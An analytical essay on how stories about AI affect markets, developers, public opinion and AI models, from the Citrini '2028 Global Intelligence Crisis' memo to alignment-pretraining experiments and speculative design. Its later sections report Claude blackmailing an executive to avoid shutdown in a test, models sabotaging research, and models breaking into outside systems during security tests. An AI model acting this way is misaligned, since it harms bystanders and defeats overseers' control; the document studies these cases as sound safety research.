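AI companies may be the exception to slow adoption that matters most for *AI 2027*. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, while OpenAI or Anthropic can give a new model to its researchers the day it is ready. Slow institutions would therefore do little to delay the first half of the scenario, which takes place almost entirely inside one company, OpenBrain, but they could delay the second half, in which AI transforms the economy and the armed forces. Tadepalli reports that people who expect slower progress usually see a technical obstacle too, because an AI that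 excels at AI research would still need data from other fields to outperform the experts in them.

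## Whom do dystopias move, and to do what?

Investors can react to a story about AI by the next morning, while hospitals and courts may take years to reorganise around the technology. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay it had developed with Alap Shah. American share prices fell the next day, and many people on Wall Street partly blamed the essay.

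### A memo from June 2028

The essay is written as a Citrini memo to investors, with the real date at the top crossed out and 30 June 2028 written next to it. By then unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026.

In this story, AI works as well as its supporters hoped. Companies use it to replace office workers, who then spend less. Firms whose sales suffer save money by buying more AI, which replaces more workers, a loop that Citrini says has "no natural brake". AI agents also do people's shopping. They compare every food delivery app and pay in ways that avoid card fees, which ruins the business of companies such as DoorDash and American Express. Eventually lenders start to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because it depends on professional salaries.

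Citrini made the scenario look like news by inventing Bloomberg headlines with quarterly results for real companies. But Citrini wrote in the preface, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction", and ended by reminding readers that it is still February 2026 and they have time to prepare. The ending returns readers to the present, as Suvin described, and the whole memo treats 2026 as the past of something still to come, which is how Jameson thought science fiction treats its own time.

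The memo offers investment advice as well as criticism. Citrini, which sells investment research, suggests that investors assess how much of their portfolios depends on assumptions that will not survive the decade. This advice makes sense only if the crisis has some real chance of happening, because a future that is merely logically possible gives investors no reason to sell shares.

### What happened on the Monday

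On 23 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.04 per cent and the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, or 1.7 per cent. Edwards's Fortune article *With his tariff plan in tatters* (2026) said the panic had two sources, "one real and one fictitious". The real one was President Trump's announcement of new tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down his old ones. The fictitious one was the memo, which Edwards blamed for much of a 3.82 per cent fall in software shares. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

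The best evidence for the memo's influence is that some of the companies it names did much worse than the market. A commenter listed three of them in a forum discussion also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. But other companies fell just as far for reasons unrelated to Citrini. The Associated Press report by Choe (2026), *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, explains the day's trading without mentioning the memo. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no "Liberation Day" from tariffs or AI risk* links IBM's fall to an Anthropic product announcement.

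| Share or index | Change on 23 February | Causes people suggested |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | −7.2% | The memo |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | The memo |
| Mastercard | −5.8% | The memo |
| IBM | −13.2% | The memo, or new programming features in Anthropic's Claude Code |
| CrowdStrike (computer security) | −9.8% | An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| United Airlines | −5.2% | Heavy snow |
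| S&P 500 | −1.0% | Tariffs, fear of AI competition, the memo |

Citrini also chose companies that it thought AI would hurt, and investors had been selling shares in such companies for weeks. Some of these shares might have fallen on the Monday anyway. A better test would compare the companies the memo named with equally exposed ones it left out.

The timing does not settle the matter either. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose. By then the memo had been public since Sunday afternoon and the tariff news since Saturday, so the slow start counts equally against both explanations.

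The memo may not have caused a definite share of the fall. Suppose the tariffs alone would have lowered the index by 0.4 per cent and the memo alone by 0.2 per cent, but each made investors more sensitive to the other, so together they lowered it by 1 per cent. The memo's contribution is then 0.2 percentage points if we count it first and 0.6 if we count it last, and neither order is more correct.

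The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thinks something like this happened. He compares the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a news broadcast. Krugman says thousands of Americans panicked because the Depression and the approach of war had already made them nervous, just as tariffs and a possible war with Iran had made investors nervous in 2026. Media historians argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938. That makes the comparison more apt, because the memo's effect may have been exaggerated too. The Financial Times, quoted by Edwards, described a world where blog posts now move the stock market, "or at least where people think that they do".

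A story with no new facts and a clear disclaimer could move prices without anyone believing it, because investors only had to think its outcome slightly more likely. A fall of 38 per cent from the memo's October peak of about 8,000 would leave the S&P 500 at 4,960, which is 28 per cent below where it closed on the Friday before publication. If investors had thought the index fairly priced, and then raised their probability of that outcome by 3.7 percentage points, they should have wanted to pay about 1 per cent less for the index (0.037 × 28), which is the whole of Monday's fall. Raising the probability could have been a reasonable correction if Citrini had pointed out a danger they had overlooked. It could also have been the mistake of Tetlock's experts, who gave higher probabilities to outcomes after working through stories about them.

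### The reply from Citadel Securities

Later that week the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, which *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes in detail. Flight mocked the idea that a hypothetical scenario on Substack could predict future employment when economists struggle to forecast it two months ahead. Citrini had not claimed to predict it, but Flight was right that many readers were treating the memo as a forecast.

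Some of Flight's evidence was about early 2026, when advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before and daily use of AI at work was stable. This evidence made a sudden collapse look less likely, but it could not rule out a collapse two years later.

He also argued that if companies automated as quickly as Citrini imagined, their demand for computing power would raise its price, and they would stop replacing workers once a computer cost more than a person for the same task. This would be the natural brake that Citrini says is missing. How soon it would work depends on whether AI gets cheaper faster than demand grows, and Citrini assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper.

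Flight also argued that the money would not disappear. When AI lowers a company's costs, its customers pay less or its owners earn more, and either can spend the difference. For total spending to collapse, wages would have to collapse while the owners of capital spent almost nothing. Krugman makes much the same argument and adds that the video rental industry was wiped out within a few years without causing a recession.

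Krugman allows one exception. If the people and companies who lost from AI were deeply in debt, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He sees no evidence of this. But mortgages and loans to software companies are a large part of Citrini's story, so the disagreement is partly about how much the likely losers owe, which economists can measure.

The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to what economists call Engels' pause, a period during Britain's industrial revolution when output per person rose but wages hardly did. AI could have a similar effect without causing a crash, which would be a milder outcome than the one Citrini described. Citrini would then have been wrong about 2028 but largely right to worry that the gains would go to the owners of the machines.

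### The Torment Nexus

Investors treated the memo as a warning, whether or not they should have. Critics often complain that technology companies read warnings as instructions. They usually make the point with a joke that the writer Alex Blechman posted in 2021, in which a science fiction author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale and a company then proudly announces that it has built "the Torment Nexus from classic sci-fi novel Don't Create the Torment Nexus".

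In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) report that most commentators accept the diagnosis. Charles Stross, for example, called the joke a worryingly accurate summary of Silicon Valley in 2023. But the books that Boucher and McAvan find most often on technology leaders' lists of favourites are Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which are not dystopias. In them, superintelligent machines look after people who no longer need to work or use money. Elon Musk's family office is named after one of the novels, Mark Zuckerberg chose another for his book club, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future".

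Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich, so some critics wonder whether the executives who read his Culture novels understood him. Boucher and McAvan think the novels are ambivalent enough to be useful to these executives. The Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, does harm for a greater good, which gives executives a way to think about the disruption they expect to cause on the way to abundance. Boucher and McAvan say the novels help people justify their plans, and explicitly deny that executives are simply trying to turn fiction into fact.

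They also quote Sam Freedman, who thinks today's technology leaders grew up on cyberpunk and see it as a prophecy of a world they must escape. If he is right, these leaders have mistaken criticism of the 1980s for a forecast, rather than a warning for a goal. Le Guin complained that some of her readers also took criticism as a forecast.

Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to the joke. Ed Finn directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, and he thinks technologists are misreading dystopias, since he cannot otherwise explain why they treat them as something to aspire to. He mentions that Sam Altman of OpenAI referred to the film *Her* when the company introduced a new version of ChatGPT, and that AI researchers joke nervously about building Skynet, the murderous system in the *Terminator* films.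 (He also argues that such stories influence the AI models trained on them, which is a separate question.)

Neither example is strong. *Her* is about a lonely man who falls in love with his operating system, but a person can want a computer that talks that well without wanting the loneliness. People who joke nervously about Skynet have probably understood the films.

The larger problem is that all this evidence is about famous people whose tastes journalists happened to record. It leaves out people who read the same books and went into other work, and people who build AI without having read them. To show that fiction changes what developers build, researchers would have to compare the work of similar developers who had read different things.

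### An experiment on AI researchers

The closest study to such a comparison is an experiment that measured opinions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each expert one of four passages to read. One came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

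The experts became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid scenario did not stand out. One respondent complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field suggests that these experts already had settled views of AI, either as a tool people control or as an agent they may not be able to control.

The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. With 22 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/22)), which is a large effect for a few minutes' reading. The passages were also not fiction, and a researcher who has read about robots since childhood may have been influenced long before the survey.

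Field also asked about instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis about shared intermediate goals, and found that 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew more about such ideas tended to be more worried. Learning about the ideas may cause worry, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

A frightening story can also encourage people who understand it correctly to build AI. Finn finds it contradictory that AI companies call the technology extremely dangerous and insist on building it quickly themselves. But Bostrom took a similar position when he told the paperclip story. Someone can fully accept the warning and still apply for a job at an AI company if they think that AI will arrive anyway and that careful builders would make it safer. Those two beliefs are the weak points in this reasoning, and AI companies have an obvious interest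 in people holding them.

### A distraction and a sales pitch

These warnings also reach the public, and critics make two complaints about their effect. The older one is that stories about catastrophe draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that wonderful stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about but may not describe the greatest risk. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Nordmann had made the same complaint about ethicists and nanotechnology.

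The other complaint is that the warnings serve as advertising for AI. This complaint became common again in September 2026, when a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that journalists reported this without asking where the idea came from. He thinks the AI industry has spent years presenting its founders as geniuses whose inventions ordinary people cannot judge, and that the extinction story flatters the founders by making those inventions sound very powerful. Ball does not think the founders are lying, because they now seem to believe the story.

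In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio accepts that AI's risks may be real but argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. He jokes that if AI can end civilisation, it can surely handle your email. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public, and that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause.

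*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and that the faster AI development that followed made people more worried about extinction. This explanation is simpler than the view that the warnings attracted the money, which the order of events does not establish. The paper adds that more investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms, and that companies have their own reason to worry about those harms, which damage their brands.

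Serazio's own research also complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. When companies pay to reach the public, they evidently prefer to promise help with things like a book club. The extinction story might still appeal to investors, who want to know how powerful the technology could become, but showing this would require evidence about investors.

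### What happens when people read the headlines

The charge of distraction implies that people who have just read a catastrophe story should be less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

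Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but, contrary to what critics feared, did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about the existential ones.

A large distraction effect would almost certainly have shown up in the three experiments, which averaged 3,600 participants each. If 900 participants in each experiment read each kind of headline, the formula above gives a detectable difference of 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.84 in Field's survey.

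However, reading a few headlines is very different from reading a novel or following years of news coverage. Survey respondents can also call both bias and extinction very serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings or a foundation with a fixed budget has to decide how much to give each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which counts against the idea that individuals are distracted but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The same paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

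To test that, researchers would have to look at what institutions do. They could count committee hearings or research grants before and after a burst of alarm, such as the months around Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and compare the change with that in countries where the subject got less attention. They would also have to decide what counts as distraction. Suppose a funder spends £8 million of a £10 million budget on present harms. Alarm about extinction then helps to double the budget, and £12 million of the £20 million goes to present harms. Their share has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent, but people working on them have 50 per cent more money. Critics could fairly complain only if the extra money would have come anyway, or if it should have gone to present harms.

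### Who benefits and whether it is true

Even if the warnings do help AI companies to raise money, it would not follow that AI is safe. A locksmith who warns about burglars may be right, even though he has locks to sell.

A speaker's motive matters when people have only that person's word to go on. Ball is right that many people accept a figure such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction because an AI researcher said it. But if a company would issue the same warning whether the danger was high or low, because the warning attracts investors, then by Bayes' rule it should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate of the danger. People who discover a sales pitch often lower theirs anyway. A researcher who gives up a good job to issue the warning could still be mistaken, but his warning may deserve more weight, because fewer people would do that if they thought the danger was low.

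A speaker's motives matter much less once they give reasons that readers can check. Citrini sells subscriptions and Citadel Securities trades shares, so both had something to gain from the argument in February 2026. Readers can still look at displaced office workers' debts to judge whether they are large enough to bring down the mortgage market. Monday's fall in share prices was not evidence about that.

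## Do stories about hostile AI make AI systems behave worse?

Stories about AI may also affect AI itself, because companies train language models on large collections of text, including novels, film reviews and essays about machines that turn on people. In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner published an essay on what he called self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that AI systems behave worse because their training text describes AI behaving badly. Fiction contains many such descriptions, as the low scores of fictional machines in SciFi-Benchmark showed. If the hypothesis is true, writing a warning about hostile AI makes hostile AI slightly more likely.

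### From web pages to an assistant

In the first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. An automatic process then adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the actual next token more probable. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model is a base model. It can plausibly continue almost any text, from a recipe to a murderer's confession, and has no settled character.

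Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, then on pairs of answers with the better one marked. Many also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Between pretraining and post-training, developers often add a shorter stage called midtraining, which uses higher-quality text.

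Pretraining could shape the assistant because post-training covers only some of the situations it will meet. A base model given the words "You are an AI assistant" has to predict what such an assistant would do, using what it learned about AI assistants from its pretraining text. Suppose that text describes 100 AIs facing shutdown, and 80 of them resist. A model that predicts well will then give resistance a high probability, even if it has no wish to survive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this starting tendency an alignment prior, meaning the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character. Post-training changes the tendency, but the old expectations may return in situations unlike any of the sample conversations.

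### The same model with different texts

To test the hypothesis, Tice and colleagues compared models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained each on about 550 billion tokens before post-training. One model's data was ordinary web text, and another's was the same text without documents about AI. For the others, they added invented documents to the ordinary text in which AIs in difficult situations act badly or well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total.

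The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so these held-out questions test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

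The table gives the share of answers in which each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
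| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

These results are good evidence that text about AI can change how a small model answers questions about its own conduct. The good examples had a large effect, and bad examples added at the end of pretraining had a large effect in the other direction. Both effects carried over to the held-out questions. Most of the good examples' effect and part of the bad examples' effect remained after post-training.

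It is much less clear that ordinary dystopian fiction does any harm. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data because it looked for general discussion of AI as well as evil robots. It would have caught news reports and technical papers as well as novels, so the fall from 45 to 31 per cent does not show what removing only the fiction would do.

The 45 per cent is also hard to interpret, because a model that answered at random would score 50 per cent. Tice and colleagues found that the model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose an answer because of its position. They asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this tendency pulls a model's score towards 50. If a model chose by position on half of the questions and picked the misaligned action on 40 per cent of the rest, it would score 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40, or 45 per cent. Some of the gap between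 the ordinary and filtered models may therefore come from how they handle multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

Bad examples spread throughout training raised the score on the main questions from 45 to 51 per cent, but had no effect on the held-out questions. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. This experiment is probably the closest to real training, where novels and essays about hostile AI are mostly scattered through the web text. The results for late additions are more relevant to developers, who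 decide which texts go into the last stage.

The invented documents were mostly nonfiction in form, such as research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, but they also included passages of science fiction and summaries of film plots. In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues added only stories about good AI, including public-domain novels rewritten so that, for instance, Huckleberry Finn has a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the mixed documents. The researchers think this may be because so much of a story is plot and scenery, or because the stories were less like the test. They did not try adding only stories about bad AI, which would have been the most direct test of whether dystopian fiction makes AI systems behave worse.

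Better post-training might also make the question less important. OLMo 3, a public model of similar size that other researchers trained without any of these documents, chose the misaligned action 15 per cent of the time. That is close to the 13 per cent for the model with good examples throughout, although the two models differ in many other ways. In the test, a model only chooses between two written options, which is much simpler than running a company's computers for a day.

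### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

Anthropic has looked for the same effect in its much larger Claude models. It started from a test, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4 monitors a fictional company's email. The model discovers that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and it threatens to expose him.

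Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this conduct. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which Claude only talked to a user, whereas in the test it could send emails on its own. They think that Claude, having no relevant training to draw on, continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

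Several experiments support this account. In a related test, in which an AI can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the prompt called the AI Claude than when it used another name. It still often behaved badly under its own name, but the difference suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character rather than to AI in general. The researchers then trained a base model on about 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI behaves well. Misconduct fell significantly, although none of the stories was written to resemble the tests. In a larger experiment, they combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

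All this is evidence that a model's expectations about AI affect its conduct and that new text can change those expectations. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model "most likely" learned its bad expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a version of Claude without science fiction.

The claim became stronger as it reached the public. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description also fits much nonfiction, including research papers about AI that deceives its makers and news stories about those papers. IFLScience went further and blamed science fiction writers.

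The success of the good stories does not show what caused the misconduct, because other remedies worked too. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations cut average misconduct on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. That improvement does not show that Claude had blackmailed people because its earlier training contained too little advice of this kind.

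A direct test would compare two models whose training texts differ only in whether they include fiction about hostile AI, and another two whose training texts differ only in whether they include research papers on the subject. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models costs about $35,000, so a university could run the experiment with models of that size. The results might not apply to a model as large as Claude.

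### When the test is a story too

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmail is harder to interpret because Summit Bridge is fictional. If a model blackmails Kyle Johnson because the prompt reads like a thriller, the blackmail may show only that the model can continue a thriller. Anthropic's researchers also deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, as *Agentic misalignment* explains. The paper adds that models preferred ethical ways when they had them, and that the company knew of no such case in real use.

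A fictional test is evidence about real conduct if models that would misbehave in reality fail it more often than models that would not. Suppose 80 per cent of models that would blackmail somebody in reality do so in the test, but so do 60 per cent of models that never would in reality. Failing the test then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by only 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. The real percentages are unknown, because nobody has a full record of how a large number of models behave outside tests.

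Passing the test can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas similar to Summit Bridge, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations unlike those dilemmas, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training.

The science writer Amanda Gefter thinks people have taken such tests far too seriously. Her essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) begins with an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. He said that GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, so it hired a human worker and lied to him, claiming to have poor eyesight. Gefter checked the transcripts, which show that researchers had guided the model, and she calls Harari's account "wildly misleading". She regards such tests as improvisation games, in which a model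 plays along with the scene it is given, and the resulting stories as marketing copy.

Gefter also draws on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks that only a system that has to keep itself in existence can care about anything, including its own survival. A living cell must constantly rebuild itself from materials around it, so things can go well or badly for it, but a chatbot's words do nothing to keep the chatbot going. Di Paolo adds that a machine that did care about existing would be a poor servant, since it might refuse a dangerous trip to Mars. Gefter concludes that we have no reason to fear that an AI will develop a will to live and trick us to avoid being shut down, unless we tell it to.

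Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but an AI with no will to live would harm a real Kyle Johnson just as much by writing to his wife. Gefter quotes the researcher Melanie Mitchell making nearly the same point, that systems with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Gefter's exception also covers more cases than it seems to. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, people can tell a model to behave like a villain without meaning to, by writing a prompt that resembles the start of a familiar story.

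A fictional scenario had already had real consequences by the time Gefter wrote. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The earliest case with a known date is from January 2026. The prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

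These models had been told that nothing was real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether a model would stop once it learned that somebody could get hurt, as might be expected if it were only playing along. The study followed an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against people outside a security test. AISI (2026) reports that no real harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and added more and more statements that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The rate of attack did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that an attack would harm a real person.

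A mistaken belief that it was all a game does not seem enough to explain this model's behaviour. The result is not conclusive, because the replays were also simulations and the model may have had other reasons to doubt what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also recognised more often that they might be in a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether the models' conduct had really improved.

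Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one. That seems right, because models also say this when it is false, so a developer who excused all such misconduct would excuse some that was real. OpenAI found signs of a model reasoning that it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its staff's ordinary use of that model.

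The institute's finding also weakens the case for blaming fiction. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing their tasks, and so favours reasoning that makes a harmful shortcut look acceptable. They had only indirect evidence for this, since they could not see how Anthropic trained the model. But if they are right, some of the misconduct would occur even without stories about hostile machines.

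### Should writers hold back?

A novelist worried about self-fulfilling misalignment has little reason to abandon a book about a murderous AI, because one more novel would make no measurable difference. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of examples of AI behaving badly, equivalent to some 38,000 such novels, throughout pretraining. These raised the base model's misalignment score by six points on the questions they were written to match, and post-training more than reversed the increase.

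Writers as a group may have some effect on models even though no single writer does, just as the exhaust from many cars adds up. A famous story also accounts for far more text than its author wrote, because people review it, summarise it and argue about it for decades.

But developers are much better placed to deal with the problem, because they choose the training text. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. Anthropic's first experiment used 14 million tokens of stories written by a language model, about as much text as a hundred novels. The main drawback that Tice and colleagues found was a loss of two to four percentage points on tests of general ability.

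Avoiding stories about hostile AI could even make AI systems behave worse. Many of the good examples in Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, which requires describing the harm. They think their filtered model did worse than the models trained on good examples partly because its training data contained almost no such situations. A story in which a machine deceives its owners, and the narrator makes clear what is wrong with that, might be useful training material, though nobody has tested this with published novels.

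Self-censorship would also deprive human readers of the warning. Legislators and engineers need to hear about dangers before they happen, and they cannot if everyone who thinks of one keeps quiet to protect the training data. Safety researchers would also have to withhold papers on how AI might deceive its makers, and Tice and colleagues would have had to withhold their test questions, because these are the kind of text the hypothesis is about.

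Blaming fiction would also be unfair to writers. Kutasov and colleagues do not ask anyone to stop writing dystopias, but a headline that blames novelists shifts responsibility from the company that built the product to people who had no say in it. Many novelists never agreed to let a company train on their books, and Anthropic has settled a lawsuit over pirated copies for $1.5 billion.

Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* reports that a growing number of AI experts want fiction about futures in which algorithms don't destroy the planet. One of them, Nina Beguš of the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a discipline called the "artificial humanities". Such stories could help readers who can imagine AI only as a schemer. Their value as training material is uncertain, because stories alone did little to improve Tice and colleagues' small models but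 clearly improved Anthropic's larger ones. Anthropic's stories explained the characters' reasons at length. This may explain the difference, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether any story about a kind AI would have worked as well.

The hypothesis doesn't apply to many dystopias. In the city where nobody can rent a room without a good enough score, the software never lies or disobeys. It does what the company built it to do, and tenants suffer because landlords and employers rely on it. A model that learned from this story to expect obedient software would learn nothing about rebellion, and the landlords would still bear some responsibility for the harm.

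## How can speculation be kept honest?

Nordmann complained that writers on technology present possible futures as approaching ones. Designers, ethicists and psychologists have developed several methods that make this harder. In most of them, the author invents only part of the future, and the rest comes from other people or past events.

### Shopping for a nanny

A design fiction is a story about an invented product, told so that people can react to the product as if they might own it. In *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from critical design, which aims to cause controversy, and from speculative design, which uses objects and scenarios to ask "what if?" even about improbable futures.

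Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, used deliberately unfinished stories. In one, two parents are going back to work and need a nanny for an hour or two at the end of the day. They visit an online shop that sells robot nannies, copy the settings their friends chose, and start to change features such as personality, skin colour and gender. The participant then fills in a gap in the story, and the researchers sort the answers by the values they express.

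They tried their unfinished stories on six volunteers and in a short group workshop. Interviews were better for finding out why people chose as they did, while people who wrote their answers said more about what happened afterwards. Some of the values, such as trust and accountability, would be on any list of ethical principles, while others were particular to childcare, such as keeping up a family's language and habits.

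The answers varied so much that Liao and Muller expect it to be hard to draw general rules from them. Whoever writes a design fiction also decides which options participants are given. In another of their stories, the owner of an apple orchard must choose between robots and migrant workers. Some participants rejected the choice, and one suggested employing people to pick the most expensive varieties and using robots for the others. A questionnaire that offered only the two original options would not have captured that answer. The nanny story has a similar flaw, which nobody seems to have challenged. It ends with the parents excited about their purchase, so participants can decide what kind of robot to buy but not whether to buy one.

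### Whose worries?

Designers tend to imagine the problems that occur to designers. In *A Practice of Hope, A Method of Action*, Matt Ward (2021), who teaches design at Goldsmiths, says that one of the most common complaints about speculative design is that it comes from a position of white, northern European privilege.

The complaint became prominent through an argument about *Republic of Salivation*, a project by Michael Burton and Michiko Nitta about a state that rations food. When the Museum of Modern Art in New York featured it online, the critic John Thackara objected that the designers had ignored the causes of the shortage. Others called such work trivialising and narcissistic. Many people already depend on rations, which a gallery visitor might see as dystopian.

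Sanchez and colleagues report a similar narrowness in research on how people use computers. They find that computer scientist Mark Weiser's influential vision of twenty-first-century computing mostly reproduced the ideals of the American middle class. They also find that researchers who write about the distant future often leave out the steps that would lead to it.

Neither source measures how much a designer's income or nationality affects the futures they imagine, and a comfortable designer can still be right about a danger. The criticism is more useful as a guide to what may be missing. Ward turns it into questions designers can ask about their own work, such as who benefits from the project, whose lives it leaves out, and who cleans the streets and repairs things in the imagined world.

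Ward also reports the suspicion that speculative designers mostly debate with one another. Reaching a larger audience has its own risks. In 2001 James Auger and Jimmy Loizeau designed an imaginary telephone that would be implanted in a tooth. Journalists reported it without the context, and *Time* magazine included it in its feature on the inventions of the year.

One remedy is to let people outside the profession write the futures. Krishna's *Beyond ‘The Circle’* (2026) describes a workshop, run with the design researcher Alessandro Ianniello, that tried this as a method of technology assessment, the study of what a technology may do to society. Six volunteers worked separately for about two hours on an online whiteboard. They read extracts from Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle* (2013), about a company that wants to make everyone's life visible, and each chose a theme such as surveillance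 or burnout. They interpreted the extracts using an approach from literary criticism, such as feminist criticism, then listed what holds society back, what pushes it forward and what future attracts it, both for the novel and for their own world. Finally, they wrote short poems, stories or provocations in which things turn out differently.

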